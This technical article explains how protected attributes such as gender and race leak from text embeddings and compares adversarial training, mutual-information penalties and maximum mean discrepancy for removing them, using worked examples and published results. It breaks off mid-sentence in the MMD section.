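# Removing protected attributes from text embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy and mutual-information penalties instead of adversarial training

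## What it means for a text embedding to carry no protected attribute

A text embedding is a vector, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors, so a much smaller model can use the vector instead of the words to predict, for example, whether a tweet is happy or sad, or what job a biography describes. Engineers like embeddings because one vector can serve many such purposes, but this also causes problems, because a vector that reveals a person's profession often also reveals the gender, race or age of the writer or of the person the text describes. A system that sorts job candidates can then use that information even if nobody intended it to.

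Researchers have tried to train encoders whose embeddings retain a person's profession but not their gender. One approach is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns to predict the attribute from the embedding and the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Another minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the groups' embedding distributions. A third minimizes an estimate of the mutual information (MI), which measures how much the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Below, X is the text, Z its embedding, Y the task label that the system should predict, and S the protected attribute it should not use.

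### Why deleting the obvious words is not enough

A simple remedy is to cut names and pronouns from the text before encoding it. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tried this on online biographies. They deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as *she*, *his* and *mr*, then trained classifiers to predict gender from the rest. To keep occupation from predicting gender, they drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so random guessing would score 50%. A logistic regression based only on which words occurred in a biography scored 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network scored 68.2%. The network gave most weight to *women*, *husband*, *mother*, *woman* and *female*. Deleting those too would still leave many ordinary words that correlate with gender, and the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all.

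Stronger encoders pick up more information about gender. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict gender from the same kind of biographies. Its accuracy was 99% on the full text and 90% after they replaced first names with "Sam" and swapped out gendered words. Some of the difference between 68% and 90% comes from sampling, since they did not balance the occupations, and occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. The rest presumably comes from a better model, more training text and a few names missing from the list.

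The measurements suggest that scrubbing names and pronouns from the biographies did not remove most of the gender information. *What's in a Name?* (2019) suggests that scrubbing likely removed most of the information about both race and gender, but offers this only as a guess at why its own bias-reduction method gained so little on scrubbed text.

Training the encoder on a task that doesn't involve the protected attribute does not remove the attribute either, because an ordinary task loss doesn't reward the encoder for discarding information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets. Each sentiment had equal numbers of tweets from each racial group, so race did not help with the task. A new classifier still recovered race from the vectors with 64.5% accuracy, and with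 71.5% when the encoder was instead trained to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Accuracy rose to 84.7% on vectors from DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. That is about what Elazar and Goldberg got (83.9%) by training a network to predict race directly.

### One objective, three penalties

The obvious fix is to add such a reward. Colombo, Staerman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Disentangled Textual Representations via Statistical Measures of Similarity*, write the general recipe as a sum of two terms:

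loss = CE(C(Z), Y) + λ · R(Z, S), where Z = f(X)

Here f is the encoder and C is the task classifier applied to its output. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. R is a penalty that should be small when Z reveals little about S, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ is too high, the classifier fails at the task. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial runs, λ = 5 left sentiment accuracy at 50%, which is chance level.

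The three families differ only in R:

- In adversarial training, R is minus the cross-entropy of a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts S from Z. The encoder's loss falls as the adversary's errors grow.
- In the mutual-information family, R is an estimate of the MI between Z and S, usually one that needs an auxiliary neural network.
- With MMD, R comes straight from the embeddings in a training batch, split by group, and has no trainable parameters of its own.

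Because these quantities have different units, λ = 1 in one family is not comparable to λ = 1 in another. A fair comparison must vary λ in each family and compare task accuracy at the same level of concealment.

### Marginal independence, and the best any classifier could do

All three penalties have the same ideal, marginal independence: Z has the same distribution in every group. For two groups,

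P(Z | S = 0) = P(Z | S = 1)

Put differently, seeing the embedding leaves the odds on S exactly where they were. The attraction is that the property carries over to everything downstream. Any prediction that a system computes from Z alone must also have the same distribution in both groups, whatever classifier someone later puts on top. (Class-conditional independence, which compares only texts that share a task label, is a different target with different consequences for fairness.)

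When Y and S are correlated, marginal independence requires losing some information about Y. In the biographies, if an embedding let a classifier name every occupation correctly, anyone could guess gender from the occupation with at least 62% accuracy. Any R that keeps gender accuracy below 62% must therefore lose some information about occupation.

Real embeddings fall short of the ideal, and total variation (TV) measures by how much. Write p₀(z) and p₁(z) for the densities of the embeddings in the two groups. Then

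TV = ½ ∫ |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| dz

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the groups are equally large. The best possible rule for guessing S looks at z and names whichever group has the higher density there. It is right with probability ½ ∫ max(p₀, p₁) dz. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their absolute difference, and each density integrates to 1, so the integral comes to 1 + TV. Hence

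best accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

Suppose embeddings fall into just three regions, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A's texts and 30%, 30% and 40% of group B's. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, so TV is half of 0.4, or 0.2, and the formula gives an accuracy of 60%. Direct calculation gives the same result, since a classifier that guesses A in the first region, B in the third and either one in the second has an accuracy of ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6.

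The formula also gives a lower bound on TV from any classifier's accuracy. No classifier is more accurate than the best possible one, so with equal groups an accuracy of a proves that TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. Elazar and Goldberg's 64.5% accuracy for race means a TV of at least 0.29. Low accuracy doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better classifier might exist.

### Measuring leakage

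The standard test is to freeze the finished encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict S from its embeddings. The experimenter then scores the probe on texts it has not seen. Leakage is that score compared with the score from always guessing the largest group.

The probe has to be a new classifier, not the one used to predict S during adversarial training. The encoder was trained against that classifier, so low accuracy may show only that the encoder has adapted to it. In Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment experiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, while a new probe with the same architecture, on the same data, reached 56.0%. Embeddings trained with MMD or MI penalties also need to be checked, because a small value of R does not by itself show that they carry no information about S.

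The kind of probe also matters. A linear probe such as logistic regression can only draw a flat boundary through the embedding space. If one group's embeddings sit at two opposite corners of a square and the other group's sit at the remaining two, both groups have the same average. Logistic regression then scores 50%, no better than chance, while a small network with a hidden layer separates the groups perfectly. A nonlinear probe is the stricter test because it can learn flat boundaries and many others. Jourdan and colleagues found that two erasure methods, LEACE and RLACE, hid gender well from logistic regression but not from a two-layer network.

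Even a nonlinear probe can miss a protected attribute that an embedding still carries. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes embeddings on which neural-network probes did no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored around 80%. The networks matched that score once the embeddings were compressed to fewer dimensions, so the original embeddings had contained the information and the networks had failed to train. Akbari and colleagues now run ten probes, three networks and seven support vector machines, and report the highest score. This is sensible, and it makes their scores a stricter test of erasure than those in papers that ran a single probe.

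Chance accuracy is 50% only when there are two groups of equal size. In the data that Akbari and colleagues used, 63.07% of the tweets in the sentiment set belong to one dialect group, while the mention set is evenly split. A probe accuracy of 63% therefore shows no leakage on the sentiment set, where always guessing the larger group does as well, but implies a TV of at least 0.26 on the mention set.

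Unequal group sizes can also hide a difference between groups. If group A supplies 75% of the texts in the three-region example, A is the better guess in every region. The best rule therefore always names A and scores 75%, the same as the majority rate, although TV is still 0.2. Training and testing the probe on equal numbers from each group fixes this. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, for which the reference is 50% with two groups and 20% with five. Their age probe scored 53.6% on an untreated model, against a reference of 20% because there were five age groups.

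Elazar and Goldberg had another reason for balancing. In some experiments they deliberately skewed the training data, for example so that men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women wrote 80% of the negative ones. On data like that, a probe could score 80% on gender from sentiment alone. They therefore trained and tested the probe on balanced data, where sentiment doesn't help predict gender.

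### Changing the encoder or changing its output

Researchers can apply a penalty while training the encoder, as in the objective above, so that the network learns different features. This requires access to the model's weights and the computing power to update them. They can also leave the encoder unchanged and transform the embeddings it produces, which is called post-hoc erasure. Jourdan and colleagues do this by deleting selected components of the embeddings and retraining only the classifier on top. Akbari and colleagues also work post hoc, with a penalty built on HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence closely related to MMD.

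Post-hoc erasure takes less compute and works on embeddings from a model that someone else controls. But it can only work with what the frozen model put into the vector, and if the model has mixed gender and profession together, removing gender afterwards may remove more of the information about profession. In both cases, the protection covers only systems that use the treated vector. Anyone who has the original text can still encode it with a different model.

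### The datasets, and what their labels are worth

Three collections of text turn up again and again in this research.

**DIAL** is drawn from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built a statistical model that learned to recognise African-American English from the demographics of the places where people tweeted. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model classified with more than 80% confidence, and used African-American and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The task is to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentions another user. They derived the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the tweets.

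**Bias in Bios** is a dataset of 397,340 biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from a public crawl of the web. It covers 28 occupations, of which the largest is professor (118,400 biographies) and the smallest is rapper (1,406). The task is to predict a person's occupation from their biography with the first sentence removed, because that sentence states the occupation. The gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography.

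**PAN16** also consists of tweets, with author gender and age as protected attributes and mention prediction as the usual task. Annotators looked up each user's LinkedIn profile and judged gender from the name and photograph, dropping unclear cases. They worked out age from a birth date or the year a degree began. Elazar and Goldberg split age at 35, whereas Hauzenberger and colleagues use five age bands. Elazar and Goldberg's 160,000 training tweets come from only 436 people, so a probe might partly rely on individuals' writing habits.

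Each of these labels only approximates the attribute it stands for, and the DIAL label is the weakest approximation. As *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out, not all African Americans speak African-American English, and not everyone who speaks it is African American. Worse, a model assigned the label using the words of the tweet, so the label is partly a function of the text the encoder reads. Elazar and Goldberg call it an extreme case for this reason. An encoder that passes the test on DIAL has hidden a dialect score, but it could still reveal the race of a Black author who tweets in standard English.

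The gender labels are binary in both datasets, so the results do not cover anyone outside those two categories. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that binary labels erase people who do not fit them. Elazar and Goldberg defend the labels as a useful approximation, arguing that many real decisions still depend on the same two categories.

Results on the biographies are also hard to compare across papers, because some researchers scrub the pronouns and some do not. *Null It Out* (2020) lists *ms.*, *mr.*, *his*, *her*, *he* and *she* first among the words its erasure method affected most, so those words were still in the text. Akbari and colleagues took their data split for frozen embeddings from that paper, and their gender probes start at 99.4%. Hauzenberger and colleagues used scrubbed biographies, and their probes start at 67.2%. Getting the probes down to 60% is a much larger achievement from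 the first starting point, since it means a drop of about 39 points rather than 7.

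## Adversarial training and the information it leaves behind

### One training step

Adversarial training takes its main technique from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained the encoder to produce features that did not reveal which of the two sources an example came from. If the source label is replaced with race or gender, the same method hides that protected attribute.

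The network has an encoder, a task classifier and an adversary. In each training step, the encoder turns a batch of texts into embeddings, the task classifier uses them to predict Y, and the adversary uses them to predict S. Backpropagation then computes the gradients of the two cross-entropy losses with respect to the weights. A gradient-reversal layer, which has no weights, sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

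The adversary's weights get the ordinary gradient, so the adversary becomes better at predicting S. The encoder gets

∂CE(Y)/∂Z − λ · ∂CE(S)/∂Z

where CE(Y) is the task classifier's loss and CE(S) is the adversary's. It therefore changes in whatever way helps the task classifier and hurts the adversary.

Suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the adversary multiplies it by a weight w and converts the result into a probability that the text comes from group 1. With z = 0.5 and w = 2, that probability is 73%. If the text is from group 1, an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1 would raise z to about 0.55 and make the group easier to predict. Reversing the gradient's sign (with λ = 1) instead lowers z to about 0.45 and the probability to 71%. Over thousands of such steps, the encoder should stop producing anything the adversary can use.

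Adversarial training with gradient reversal is still in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) puts a gradient reversal layer in front of a gender classifier, while a second classifier predicts a hiring score. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses a gradient reversal layer with RoBERTa.

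### What the adversary's error measures

The adversary's loss is related to mutual information, but the inequality points in an unhelpful direction. Write H(S) for the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the embedding and H(S|Z) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Let p(s|z) be the true probability of group s given embedding z, and q(s|z) the probability that the adversary assigns. The adversary's cross-entropy is the average of −log q(S|Z). Adding and subtracting log p(S|Z) inside that average splits it into two parts:

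CE(S) = H(S|Z) + average KL(p‖q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so CE(S) is at least H(S|Z), and therefore

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − CE(S)

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021) give the same bound in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, although the first line of their printed version has a sign error.

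H(S) depends only on the data, so an encoder that raises CE(S) pushes down the right-hand side. That is a lower bound on the mutual information, and lowering it doesn't force the mutual information itself down. The gap between the two is exactly the average KL divergence, so the encoder can satisfy the objective in two ways: by removing information about S, or by making the adversary's probabilities worse while the information stays where it is. (A penalty built on an upper bound would not have this particular loophole.)

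The square from the discussion of probes, with each group at two opposite corners, is an extreme case. With equal groups, H(S) is 1 bit, and since the embedding determines the group, the mutual information is also 1 bit. A linear adversary can do no better than predict 50/50 for every text, so its loss is 1 bit per text and the lower bound is zero. That adversary's weights on the embedding are also zero, so no gradient flows back to the encoder. All the group information can therefore remain in the embedding while the adversary's loss indicates that it has been removed.

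*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of gradient reversal, describes the resulting features as indistinguishable only as far as the domain classifier is concerned.

### Why the training is unstable

An optimal adversary's loss would never exceed H(S), because it could ignore the embedding and assign each group a probability equal to its share of the data. A real adversary is always a little behind the encoder, and its loss has no upper bound. If it gives the correct group a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that text is about 10 bits.

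Consider a task with two equally common labels, two equally common groups and λ = 1. The ideal encoder has a task loss of zero and keeps the adversary at chance, where its loss is 1 bit, for a total of 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Another encoder reduces task predictions to chance, for a task loss of 1 bit, but makes the adversary assign high probability to the wrong group, for an adversary loss of 10 bits. Its total is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, so gradient descent favours it, at least until the adversary adapts. Raising λ gives the adversary's loss more weight, while the second encoder's task loss stays at 1 bit. In their 2021 paper, Colombo and colleagues call this a degeneracy and note that it appears as λ increases.

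The adversary also changes at every step, so the encoder is chasing a moving target. The one-number example shows what can happen. Let z be +a for every text in group 1 and −a for every text in group 0, and update a and w at the same time with step size η. Write σ for the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong group. The updates are

w → w + ησa and a → a − ησw

Squaring both and adding them gives

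new (w² + a²) = (1 + η²σ²) · old (w² + a²)

The attribute is hidden only when a = 0, and training settles there only if w = 0 too. Instead, each step moves the pair further from that point as they circle it. As w grows, the encoder pushes a down through zero until the groups have swapped sides. The adversary then misclassifies everyone, so w reverses and the cycle repeats. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, yet a new probe would score 100% at almost any moment, because it only has to learn which side each group is on at that moment. Real encoders have hundreds of dimensions and a task loss that constrains them, so they will not behave this simply, but the example shows that an adversary's accuracy can average near chance even when the adversary has the capacity to predict the attribute.

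Some researchers avoid adversarial training. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) give less weight to training examples whose demographic group is easy to predict. They say they chose non-adversarial methods because adversarial training "is known to be difficult to stabilize".

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

Elazar and Goldberg first showed that text representations can retain a protected attribute after adversarial training, even when the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. Their recurrent encoder had a single layer, and the task classifier and adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each. During training, the adversary's accuracy peaked early, then dropped and fluctuated around 50%, which is chance on their balanced data.

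Probes trained after adversarial training did better than the adversary on every task. The table gives accuracies in percent, with and without adversarial training.

| Task and attribute | Task, without | Task, with | Probe, without | Probe, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race (DIAL) | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race (DIAL) | 81.2 | 81.5 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender (PAN16) | 77.5 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
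| Mention, age (PAN16) | 74.7 | 72.5 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary removed some information about the protected attribute in every case. For race in the sentiment task, it eliminated 59% of the probe's advantage over chance, but for gender only 16%. Task accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

The attribute was still readable in the tweets that the encoder had trained on, so overfitting alone does not explain the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the encoder's training data and tested them on the other 10%, where the probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 DIAL tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe recovered race with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the original development set.

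They also traced most of the leak to the recurrent layer. Probe accuracy was 67.8% when they combined the recurrent layer of a leaky encoder with the word vectors of a better-protected one, and 59.3% for the opposite combination. The word vectors contributed too. Tweets that at least nine of ten probes classified correctly tended to contain rarer words, such as *Bestfrand*, than tweets that split the probes evenly. A rare word appears in few training batches, so adversarial training seldom updates its vector.

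Strengthening the adversary did not reliably remove the remaining information. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units in place of 300. For race in the sentiment task, none did better than the original. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, slightly worse than using no adversary. Raising λ also had inconsistent effects. It helped with gender and age, but for race, λ = 3 left the probe's accuracy at 60.2%, and at values above 5 main-task accuracy never exceeded 50%.

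Using several adversaries together, each starting from different random weights, worked better. Five of them reduced the race probe's accuracy to 54.8% and the gender probe's to 54.1%, with sentiment accuracy at 63.8% and mention accuracy at 74.3%. This may be because a shift that defeats one adversary may not defeat the other four. But each adversary adds its own reversed gradient, so adding adversaries is much like raising λ. With five, the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never trained.

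The results were worse on skewed data, where each sentiment was split 80/20 between the two racial groups. The race probe scored 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Every larger adversary did worse than the standard one. Using five adversaries together lowered the probe's score only to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should rely on adversarial training to make text embeddings invariant to a sensitive attribute.

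### Whether the probes work on new text

A year later, Elazar and four other researchers re-examined this result. Their replication did find leakage, but their main finding was that the probes generalise poorly. Later papers sometimes treat the follow-up as a confirmation. Colombo and colleagues (2021), for example, cite it for the observation that classifiers trained afterwards clearly outperform the adversary.

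In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments on PAN16. They set aside a test set of 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They then applied the probes trained on PAN16, without retraining, to text from other collections. The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent on embeddings from the ordinary and adversarially trained encoders.

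| Test texts | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, held-out authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 new authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Tweets labelled by crowdworkers | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

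Outside PAN16, the probes perform close to chance on both the adversarially trained encoder and the ordinary one, which was trained without an adversary. The one exception is age in blogs, where the adversarially trained encoder leaks more. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that the probes had learned correlations specific to one collection of tweets, and that these would not bias the model's decisions on new text. They also showed 28 people the tweets whose authors' gender the probes had identified most confidently. The people's ratings did not differ significantly between male and female authors, which fits this explanation.

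This weakens the gender and age results considerably. If the ordinary encoder held little general information about gender, the adversary had little to remove, and a residue of 3 or 4 points within one dataset is weak evidence of what would happen in use. A better test would be to collect new text from new people and run the probe on that.

This result does not show that adversarial training works, though. On PAN16, the probes still beat chance on authors they had never seen, so they were not just recognising individuals. Barrett and colleagues did not test race, where the leak was larger and persisted on 166,000 new tweets, although these came from the same corpus. They also applied an already trained probe to new text, which is an easier test for the encoder to pass than training a new probe on that text. Embeddings of blog posts might encode gender in a different direction from embeddings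 of tweets. The old probe would then score 50%, while someone with labelled blog posts could train one that worked. The transferred probe helps predict whether a deployed classifier will use gender by accident, since that classifier also learned from the old data, but it is not enough to determine whether the embedding contains gender information. Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main point, that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

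### Adversarial Scrubber

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, tried to repair the method. Their system, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a two-layer network called the scrubber on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, and uses the scrubber's output as the embedding. Training alternates between two updates. The adversary first takes a step toward predicting S. Then BERT, the scrubber and the task classifier together take a step to reduce

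CE(Y) − λ₁ · H(adversary's output) + λ₂ · δ

H is the entropy of the adversary's predicted probabilities, which is highest when the adversary assigns every group the same probability. The δ term is roughly the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct group.

Unlike gradient reversal, the entropy term doesn't reward the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, because entropy with two groups cannot exceed 1 bit. In the one-number example, the term pulls *a* towards zero from either side instead of driving the groups past each other. This is probably why training worked with λ₁ = 10 on the tweets and biographies, whereas Elazar and Goldberg's runs had trouble at 5, although the two weights multiply different quantities.

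The δ term still has the old fault. When the attribute had two values, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, which left the information in place for any probe to recover. They set λ₂ to zero on every dataset except one that had three gender labels. On that one, δ without the entropy term left the probe's F1 score at 49.5, scarcely below the 51.0 without any adversary, and both terms together brought it down to 29.8. (F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing there scores 33.3.)

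The paper also has a proof that training converges without leaking S, but the conditions are demanding:

- The adversary's loss is a smooth, convex function of its weights.
- Some setting of BERT and the scrubber gives an embedding with no information about S, and training starts from that setting, with an adversary that always predicts the largest group.
- Training converges.
- The adversary is strong enough to predict S from the embedding as accurately as possible.

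The first and last conditions are hard to meet together. A linear adversary has a convex loss but misses patterns like the four corners of the square. Adding hidden layers lets it find such patterns but generally makes the loss non-convex. The assumed starting point is also unrealistic, since the experiments began from pretrained BERT, whose embeddings of biographies predicted gender with an F1 of 99.2. Convergence to a good solution with an optimal adversary is more or less what had failed in 2018, so the proof assumes that most of the difficulty has already been solved.

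Adversarial Scrubber's results were much better than earlier ones on some datasets. Compared with BERT trained only on the task, it reduced the F1 of a gender probe on PAN16 from 68.6 to 48.6, with no loss on mention prediction. On DIAL, F1 fell from 81.7 to 58.2 for the race probe and from 76.9 to 72.9 for sentiment. The race probe's accuracy was still 8.2 points above chance. Elazar and Goldberg's five adversaries had left it 4.8 points above chance, but their encoder held much less race information to begin with. The protection applies only to the scrubber's output. In the same trained model, a probe could still predict race from BERT's own embedding with an F1 of 69.7.

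Two of the probe scores may be misleading. The age probe on PAN16 had an F1 of 50.5, which looks like chance, but its accuracy was 4.7 points above chance. On the biographies, the gender probe scored 57.1 while an occupation probe scored 99.9. Occupation alone predicts gender with about 62% accuracy, so the gender probe seems to have missed information in the embeddings, although F1 and accuracy are different measures. The 99.9 is also surprising, since Orgad and Belinkov got 86.4% accuracy from BERT on the same task.

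### Newer probes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a small neural-network probe with scikit-learn's default settings. In 2026, Akbari and colleagues re-evaluated Adversarial Scrubber and several other erasure methods with a stricter set of ten probes. They used embeddings from BERT fine-tuned on the task. Even with the best of these earlier methods, the probes predicted the attribute more accurately than always guessing the largest group would, by 12 points for race in the mention task, 13 for race in the sentiment task and 14 for gender in the biographies. Akbari and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a kernel penalty, but they applied the same probes to every method. On the evenly split mention set, a 12-point excess means a total variation distance of at least 0.24 between the groups' embeddings.

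Their sentiment data is less balanced than the version in the Adversarial Scrubber paper, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. Even so, the difference on the biographies is hard to attribute to the data alone. A probe score of 57.1 looked close to chance in 2021, but by 2026 a probe reached about 68% accuracy on the older method that leaked the least.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also describes adversarial erasure as often incomplete and potentially unstable, and replaces the adversary with a kernel penalty too. Outside text, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern as the 2018 work, using a simpler probe. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attribute as training went on, yet logistic regression on the finished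 embeddings still recovered considerable information about it. Strengthening the adversary did lower the probe's balanced accuracy in most cases.

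## Maximum mean discrepancy as a training penalty

MMD uses only smooth functions of the embedding, and a short formula gives the one that best separates the groups. Training therefore doesn't need an adversary that has to be updated as the encoder changes.

The measure comes from statistics. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) used it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, which extends their earlier conference paper, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, to test whether two samples came from the same distribution. Biologists could use such a test to decide whether to pool gene-activity data from two laboratories, for example. In the fairness setting, the two samples are the groups' embeddings in a training batch.

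### The largest gap between two averages

Suppose a function f gives every embedding a score. If the embeddings have the same distribution in both groups, the average score is the same in both for every f. Otherwise, the averages differ for some f. The largest gap between the averages that any f can produce therefore measures how different the groups are. The choice of f has to be limited, because doubling every score doubles the gap.

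One possible limit on f is that its values lie between −1 and 1. Half the largest gap is then the total variation distance (TV). Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, explain that TV makes a poor penalty because its gradient is zero when the groups don't overlap and it is hard to estimate from samples. In a batch of 64 different texts, hardly any two embeddings coincide, so f can be 1 on every embedding from one group and −1 on every embedding from the other. The estimated TV is then 1 whatever the encoder does.

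MMD allows only smooth functions, which it builds from a kernel. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. With σ = 1, embeddings one unit apart score 0.607 and embeddings two units apart score 0.135. The functions are sums of kernels centred at different points (and limits of such sums):

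f(t) = a₁k(c₁, t) + a₂k(c₂, t) + …

‖f‖² = the sum of aᵢaⱼk(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all i and j

Each term of f is a bump of height aᵢ at the point cᵢ. A function that changes sharply between two nearby points needs tall bumps of opposite sign, which give it a large norm ‖f‖. With σ = 1 and a norm of at most 1, the scores of two points that are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1. MMD is the largest gap within this limit:

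MMD = the largest value of (average of f in group 0 − average of f in group 1), over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

### The same number from similarities

Nobody has to search through these functions, because MMD also has a formula that uses only kernel values:

MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 · average k between the groups

The proof treats each embedding z as a vector φ(z) in a larger space, usually an infinite-dimensional one, where the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′) is k(z, z′). Each allowed function f is also a vector in that space, and its score for z is the inner product ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the averages of φ(Z) in the two groups. The average score in group 0 is then ⟨f, μ₀⟩, so the gap is

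⟨f, μ₀ − μ₁⟩

When f has length at most 1, this inner product is largest if f has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ₀ − μ₁, so MMD = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖. Squaring gives MMD² = ⟨μ₀, μ₀⟩ + ⟨μ₁, μ₁⟩ − 2⟨μ₀, μ₁⟩. Each inner product is an average of kernel values, which gives the formula.

### An adversary that needs no training

The proof also identifies the best function. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to a constant it is

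f*(t) = average k between t and group 0 − average k between t and group 1

The witness function gives an embedding a positive score if it is more similar, on average, to group 0 than to group 1. In one illustration, the samples come from a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

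The witness function can also serve as a classifier that guesses the group from the sign of the score. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) points out that, with equally large groups, this is the same as comparing an embedding's average similarity to each group. The classifier serves the same purpose as the adversary, but training it only requires averaging over the current batch, so it is never out of date.

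In the one-number example of adversarial training, with the groups at +a and −a, the encoder and adversary circled a = 0 without settling there. With MMD and σ = 1,

MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−2a²)

and its gradient is 8a · exp(−2a²), which has the same sign as a. Gradient descent therefore pulls a towards zero from either side. From a = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, the next values are 0.26, 0.08 and 0.02.

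MMD is less flexible than adversarial training because its witness function is the best adversary only among functions of bounded norm, and a probe can use functions outside that class.

### A worked example with four points

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, group 0 sits at {0, 1}, group 1 sits at {1, 2}, and σ = 1. Within group 0, each point has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.607 to the other point, so the average over all four ordered pairs is 0.803. Group 1 gives the same average. The four pairs between the groups have similarities of 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, which average 0.587. So

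MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 · 0.587 = 0.432

The witness function gives the same answer. The two bumps at 1 cancel, leaving half a bump at 0 minus half a bump at 2. Rescaled to norm 1, the function equals 0.658 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.658 at 2. The group averages are 0.329 and −0.329, so the gap between them is 0.658, and its square is 0.432.

If these four points were the whole population, that would be the exact value. In training they are a sample, and then 0.432 is too high on average, because it counts each point's similarity to itself. Two different texts from the same group almost never have identical embeddings, so these self-comparisons make each group look more uniform than it is. The unbiased estimate leaves them out:

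| Estimate | Within group 0 | Within group 1 | Between groups | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.432 |
| Unbiased | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.039 |

The unbiased estimate is correct on average but can be negative. If both groups consisted of the points {0, 1}, the biased estimate would be 0 and the unbiased one −0.393. A negative value means only that the two samples are more alike than two random samples from one distribution usually are.

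With n₀ and n₁ texts in the groups, and κ₀ and κ₁ for the average similarity of two different texts from the same group, the biased estimate exceeds the true MMD² on average by

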